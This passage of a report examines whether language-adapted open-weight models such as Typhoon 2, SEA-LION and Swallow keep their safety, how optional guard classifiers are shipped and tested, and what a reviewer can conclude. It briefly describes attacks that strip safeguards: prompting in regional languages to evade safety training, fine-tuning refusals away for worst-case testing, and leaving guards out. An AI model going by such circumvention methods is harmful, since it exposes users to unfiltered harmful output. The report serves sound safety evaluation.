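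Shang and colleagues transferred safety to Llama base checkpoints, which many developers start from. But they tested whether it lasted by training the models for only a single pass through a set of English math problems. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens of Thai could weaken it far more. Developers might get better results by transferring the safety after that pretraining, although the teacher learned its safety from English text and may judge Thai answers poorly.

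### Choosing a method

The methods differ greatly in cost, and most of the evidence for their durability comes from short training in English.

| Method | Main cost | Durability | Evidence in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | Thousands of examples, checked by native speakers | Later training can erode the refusals | Fewer harmful answers in Japanese |
| Replay | Safety examples equal to 1% to 5% of the training data | Strong in short English fine-tuning | No results for an adapted model |
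| Chat vector | One calculation, no training | Unknown under later training | Less toxic text in Traditional Chinese |
| Merging | Many trial settings, each of which needs testing | Mixed results | Better instruction following in Thai, refusal not measured |
| Safety pretraining | About 100 billion tokens of rewritten text in Maini and colleagues' version | Better than ordinary safety training in short English fine-tuning | No results |
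| Transferred safety | Further training with a teacher model | Somewhat better than ordinary safety training for Llama | No results |

A developer who starts from a Llama base checkpoint can try the chat vector first because it takes almost no compute, then add refusals in the target language and harmless prompts that sound dangerous to the instruction data. Replay is a more natural choice for a developer who starts from a chat model. Safety pretraining makes sense mainly for groups that train their own models from scratch, such as the Japanese consortium organised by NII.

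Training the model on mathematics or tool use after teaching it to refuse may undo the refusal training, so the developer should include some safety examples in the last stage. The developer should then test the finished model without the guard, using the exact files that people will download. Compressed versions for home computers need their own test because compression also changes the weights.

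## Judging what a shipped but optional guard proves

A reader who concludes that an adapted model is safe because it was released with a guard is making five separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What publishing the guard contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer saw the risk | A document that describes the risk, or a safeguard built for it | Supports the claim |
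| The guard detects harm on the developer's tests | Recall and false positive rate on test data that the developer describes | Supports the claim if test results come with it |
| The developer's own service runs the guard | Documentation of the service, or a test of it | Nothing |
| Businesses that use the model run the guard | A survey, an audit or the businesses' own code | Makes it possible, but doesn't show that it happens |
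| The released model is safe without the guard | Tests of the published weights on their own | Nothing |

The claims are independent, because a model might refuse reliably even if nobody runs the guard, and a well-guarded service might use a model that refuses nothing.

Pipatanakul and colleagues gave Thai language and culture as their reasons for building Typhoon2-Safety. The guard therefore shows that they expected harmful Thai content, but not that they had found, or even looked for, a loss of refusals in their chat models.

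The claim that the developer's own service runs the guard is the easiest to check from outside, if the operator agrees to a test. Suppose a reviewer runs the guard and the chat model locally on 200 harmful Thai prompts. The guard flags 120, and the chat model answers 50 of those. The reviewer then sends all 200 prompts to the hosted service. If all 120 flagged prompts get the same fixed message, including the 50 that the local model answered, the service almost certainly runs this guard or a very similar one. If the service declines in varied wording, the cause could instead be a different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) or a newer version of the model.

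### Typhoon 2

The launch post, SCB 10X's *Introducing ‘Typhoon 2’* (2025), lists the guard as a "Safety Classifier Model (Preview)" that assesses input and gives alerts about unsuitable content. An alert doesn't block anything, and the description doesn't mention that the guard can also label the model's answers. Yet the post ends with a much broader claim: "With enhanced safety features, it can be effectively applied across all platforms."

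The preview guard is the only safety feature in the post's list, and it would be awkward to run on some of those platforms. SCB 10X recommends the 1B and 3B chat models for smartphones. At two bytes per weight, the 1B model takes about 2 gigabytes of memory, and the guard as published would add another 1.1. A phone app developer therefore has a strong reason to leave the guard out.

SCB 10X is more cautious in the guard's own model card, where it describes the classifier as "still undergoing development" and recommends that developers assess the risks of their own use. The MIT licence lets anyone use and change the guard. All four texts in the card's sample code are user prompts, so a business that wants an output filter has to work out whether to give the guard the answer alone or the request as well. The code also cuts off any text beyond the tokenizer's length limit, so a harmful passage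 after that point would go unchecked.

A developer who starts from the chat model may never learn that the guard exists. The model card for SCB 10X's *Typhoon2-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* claims "some level of guardrails" but doesn't mention the guard, Typhoon2-Safety, and the card's sample code doesn't load it. The card does link to the technical report, which describes the guard.

It is also unclear whether these "guardrails" are refusals trained into the weights or depend partly on the system prompt. The system prompt in the card's first example tells the model to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", but the example for calling external tools replaces it with a single line about composing functions. If the guardrails depend partly on the first prompt, a developer who copies the tool example loses some protection. A reviewer should test the model with both prompts.

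On the model card for the newer Typhoon2.5-Qwen3-4B, SCB 10X repeats the sentence about guardrails, again without naming a guard. The published tests of Typhoon2-Safety are older than this model, so they can't support any claim about it.

The Typhoon 2 release is therefore evidence that its developers saw a risk and that the guard detects harm on their tests. It provides no evidence that SCB 10X's own service or other businesses run the guard, and it includes no test of how often the chat models refuse harmful requests.

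### SEA-LION and SEA-Guard

AI Singapore's guard is easier to use without special hardware because the organisation offers an online endpoint for the 12B guard, according to its *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-Guard-12B-2602* (2026). A business can send messages to the endpoint and get back "safe" or "unsafe". AI Singapore therefore runs the guard as a service for others, but this doesn't show that it uses the guard to filter its own chat service.

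The evidence that the guard detects harm is fairly strong. Tasawong and colleagues report that on their group's own tests of Southeast Asian cultural content, the 12B version had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 79.5 for prompts and 75.2 for answers. ShieldGemma, the best of the older guards on prompts, scored 75.1 and 55.2.

Still, AI Singapore advises human oversight and warns against relying on the guard's labels alone. Operators should also look at the guard's policy. In one example in the sample code, a user asks why Thai people are so good at maths, and the assistant replies that this isn't true. A comment gives "unsafe" as the correct label for that reply, but some operators would call it tactless and allow it.

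In GovInsider's interview *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships for AI products, said the guard can be used as an additional layer of safety. That description assumes the model has safeguards of its own. But AI Singapore warns that version 4.5 of SEA-LION has had no safety alignment, and the same warning appears on the card for *Gemma SEA LION v4 27B IT NVFP4*, a compressed version of an earlier model. For such models, the guard may be the main layer of safety.

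Pereira made a stronger claim about the chat models themselves. According to GovInsider, he said that SEA-LION's fluency in the region's languages makes it more resilient against people who use those languages to get around safety training. This is plausible because a model that understands a Thai request better may also recognise the harm in it, but it may also answer a harmful request more capably. The interview appeared before version 4.5, and AI Singapore states on that version's card that the model "was not tested for robustness against adversarial prompting". Without such a test, Pereira's claim remains a hypothesis.

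The card for version 4.5 was last updated on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the guard's card. It tells developers to take their own security measures but doesn't name SEA-Guard. Its longest example is a housing assistant. The model outputs a tool call, the code runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives its final answer. No guard checks any of these steps. The example's tools only return made-up flat listings and calculate mortgage payments, so little can go wrong. A developer who reused the loop for an assistant that sends messages or money would need to add checks.

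The same card lists a "Toxicity" test, which measures how well the model detects toxic text. A hurried reader could mistake this for a safety result, but a model can be good at detecting toxic text and still write it on request.

SEA-Guard may be better at recognising harmful answers from Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT, an earlier SEA-LION model, because Tasawong and colleagues used it as one of four models to write the answers in the guard's training data. This advantage may not extend to version 4.5, which comes from a Qwen model. AI Singapore publishes both the guard and the chat models, so it is well placed to test them together.

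Other companies also host these models. The sample call in Cloudflare's *gemma sea lion v4 27b it* sends a question to the chat model with no separate guard step. A business that builds on such a service has to find out whether the host filters anything and add its own guard if it doesn't. The same applies to the Indian model Sarvam-M. Its developer released it in May 2025, and NVIDIA began hosting it two months later, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025). A statement such as "this model is filtered" needs to specify which service it refers to.

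### Swallow and the Indic models

The model card for Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B Instruct v0.3 mentions no guard, and its sample code only asks the model for a story. In the card, the Swallow LLM team also warns that it has not tuned the model for safety. A reviewer of this release has no guard to overrate and can go straight to testing the weights. Other Japanese releases may be documented differently.

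Some developers of Indic models say they trained the model itself for safety. The team behind Krutrim-2, a 12B model from the Indian company Ola, included safety examples in its fine-tuning data. Krutrim reports that the team then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, partly to improve safety. The Nanda developers used safety data for a similar purpose. These claims are about the released model, so a reviewer can check them by running it without a guard.

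Other developers publish Hindi guards that aren't tied to a particular adapted chat model. Such a guard shows that its developer saw a risk, but it isn't evidence about the developer of the chat model a business runs with it.

Reviewers of these guards also need to record exact versions. FrontiersMind's *Nandi-Mini-600M-GuardRails*, the page for a small English and Hindi guard, has a heading that names a 150M model instead. IndicGuard is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with Gemma 3 4B. The sample code for the guard from Bramhecha and colleagues loads a copy of Gemma compressed to four bits per weight. A business that runs the guard on a different copy may get different labels, so it should repeat at least part of the test before relying on the published scores.

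### Safety as a property of the whole system

Meta holds that developers should judge the safety of the complete service. In its model card for Llama 3.1, reproduced in NVIDIA's catalogue, it writes that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation". Meta expects developers to add safeguards as needed, offers Llama Guard 3 as one, and includes its safeguards by default in its demonstration systems. Google similarly encourages developers, in its model card for Gemma 3, to add safeguards that suit their products.

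One good reason for this view is that the same Thai answer about medicine doses may be appropriate in a hospital's internal tool and dangerous in a children's app, and only the operator knows which it is building. Operators can also correct a filter after release, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't change copies already downloaded. Judging a bank's chatbot by its weights alone would also ignore most of what protects the bank's customers.

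Meta recommended "additional" guardrails for Llama 3.1, a model it had also trained to refuse, so those guardrails add to the model's own refusals. If an adapted model has few refusals of its own, an operator following the same advice has to rely much more on the filter.

The view also depends on somebody adding the filter. Suppose a small Thai shop builds a chatbot from a Typhoon 2 model based on Llama 3.1. Meta expects downstream developers to add safeguards, and SCB 10X asks them to assess the risks of both the chat model and the guard. Each request is reasonable, but the final responsibility falls on the shop, which may know less about language models than anyone else involved. AI Singapore's disclaimer goes further and asks users as well as developers to do their own safety fine-tuning, which most users can't do.

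### Safety as a property of the released weights

The opposing view is that a reviewer should judge an open-weight model as if its safeguards had been removed. The developer can't enforce their use or recall the weights, so it has to expect that some people will run the model without the safeguards.

This view has a moderate and a strict form. The moderate form removes only the separate guard and tests the model as people download it. This is the right test for a shop that doesn't know about the guard.

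The strict form also removes the refusals, assuming that a determined person would do so. OpenAI took this approach before it released gpt-oss, the starting point of one of the newest Swallow series. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured what it could do. They found it less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold.

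Under the strict form, an adapted model that has lost its refusals counts as no worse than one that has kept them, because the test removes refusals from both. The test measures only whether the adaptation itself adds a dangerous ability. For a Thai model, the reviewer would remove the refusals from the parent and the adapted model and compare what each can do in Thai. The adapted model might write more convincing scam messages. It is much less likely to know more about weapons, since ordinary Thai web text contains little that the parent hadn't already learned in English. The strict test is therefore most useful for rare, extreme harms and of little use for everyday ones.

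If reviewers judged only the weights, developers would get no credit for publishing a guard, and some might stop doing so. A reviewer can avoid this by reporting one result for the model with its guard and another for the model alone. The first applies to services that run the guard and the second to everyone else, and a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on the other.

### Licences and official rules

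None of the upstream licences requires people to run a filter, and only some restrict how they use a model. SCB 10X publishes its Qwen-based chat models under Apache 2.0, and AI Singapore uses the MIT licence for version 4.5. Neither licence limits what the model may be used for. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, and developers who share an adapted model have to pass the licence on. Google's terms for Gemma are similar, but its list of prohibited uses also covers attempts to get around safety filters, which is the closest any of these terms comes to protecting a guard.

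Several sets of licence terms can apply to one model. Swallow LLM lists both Meta's and Google's terms for Llama 3.1 Swallow, probably because Gemma generated much of the instruction data. The released licence can also differ from the one the developers announced. AI Singapore, for example, published the 12B SEA-Guard under Google's Gemma terms instead of the promised share-alike licence. A business should follow the licence that comes with the files it downloads.

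In the European Union, the main question is whether adaptation turns a developer into the legal provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. Training compute is approximately

6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

When the model's size stays the same, the developer can compare token counts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Swallow LLM reports about 200 billion for continued pretraining, or about 1.3% of that number. The team would have needed about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 25 times as many as it used. Typical language adaptations are therefore far below that threshold.

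Crossing the threshold would mainly add documentation and copyright duties. The European Union's safety duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. By the formula above, training an 8B Llama model took less than a tenth of that. Under the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice, developers of systemic-risk models can use filters as one kind of safeguard, but they should also make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, given how they release the model. A guard that downloaders can leave out would be weak evidence of such robustness.

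Guidance is softer in the three countries where most of these models are used. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and the government's guidelines for businesses are voluntary. India's governance guidelines, published in November 2025, are also voluntary. Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency has issued guidance for organisations that use generative AI. A reviewer can't determine from such general guidance whether a particular guard is good enough.

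Other laws may matter more to an operator. Insulting the monarchy is a crime in Thailand, so a Thai service has a legal reason to use a guard that covers the subject, whether or not the parent model ever refused such requests. Good results on that subject support the claim that the guard reduces legal risk in Thailand, but not that it replaces refusals lost in adaptation.

### A checklist for reviewers

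1. Claim: Write down in one sentence what the release is supposed to prove, and match it to one of the five claims. If it combines several, split it.
2. Versions: Record the exact chat model, guard, system prompt and compression. Reject test results for a different version unless the developer explains why they still apply.
3. Documentation: Read the chat model's card and sample code as a new user would. Check whether they name the guard, load it and act on its labels.
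4. Guard tests: Ask for recall and the false positive rate in each language, and for the source of the test data. Discount results on data that resembles the guard's training data.
5. Joint test: Ask for the attack success rate of the model and guard together, next to that of the parent alone. If nobody has measured it, the claim that the guard replaces lost refusals is unproven.
6. Model alone: Ask for the same test without the guard, on the files that people download and with each system prompt that the documentation suggests.
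7. Developer's service: Ask whether the guard checks prompts, answers or both, which threshold it uses, what happens when it fails and since when it has been running.
8. Other businesses: Ask for a survey or for code. Download counts don't show use.
9. Extreme harms: If the adaptation added specialist knowledge, for example in chemistry or computer security, ask what the model can do once its refusals are gone.
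10. Publicity: Compare the launch post and interviews with the model cards. Where they disagree, use the more cautious wording until the developer provides evidence for the stronger one.
11. Terms: List the licences of the chat model, its parent and the guard, and check which local laws apply to the service.

### Two sample statements

Both statements describe the Typhoon 2 release.

**Overstated:** "Typhoon 2 is safe for Thai users because it comes with Typhoon2-Safety, which detects harmful content better than guards from Meta."

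SCB 10X published a preview guard, Typhoon2-Safety, as a separate download alongside its Typhoon 2 chat models. In the developers' own tests, the guard averaged an F1 of 76.1 on six Thai benchmarks, compared with 63.6 for the best of Meta's guards. About half of that lead came from a benchmark built the same way as the guard's training data. The developers did not test the guard on the chat models' own answers. The sample code for the 7B chat model does not load the guard, so people who follow it rely on whatever refusals the chat model has. The developers did not report in the release how often that model refuses harmful requests in Thai.
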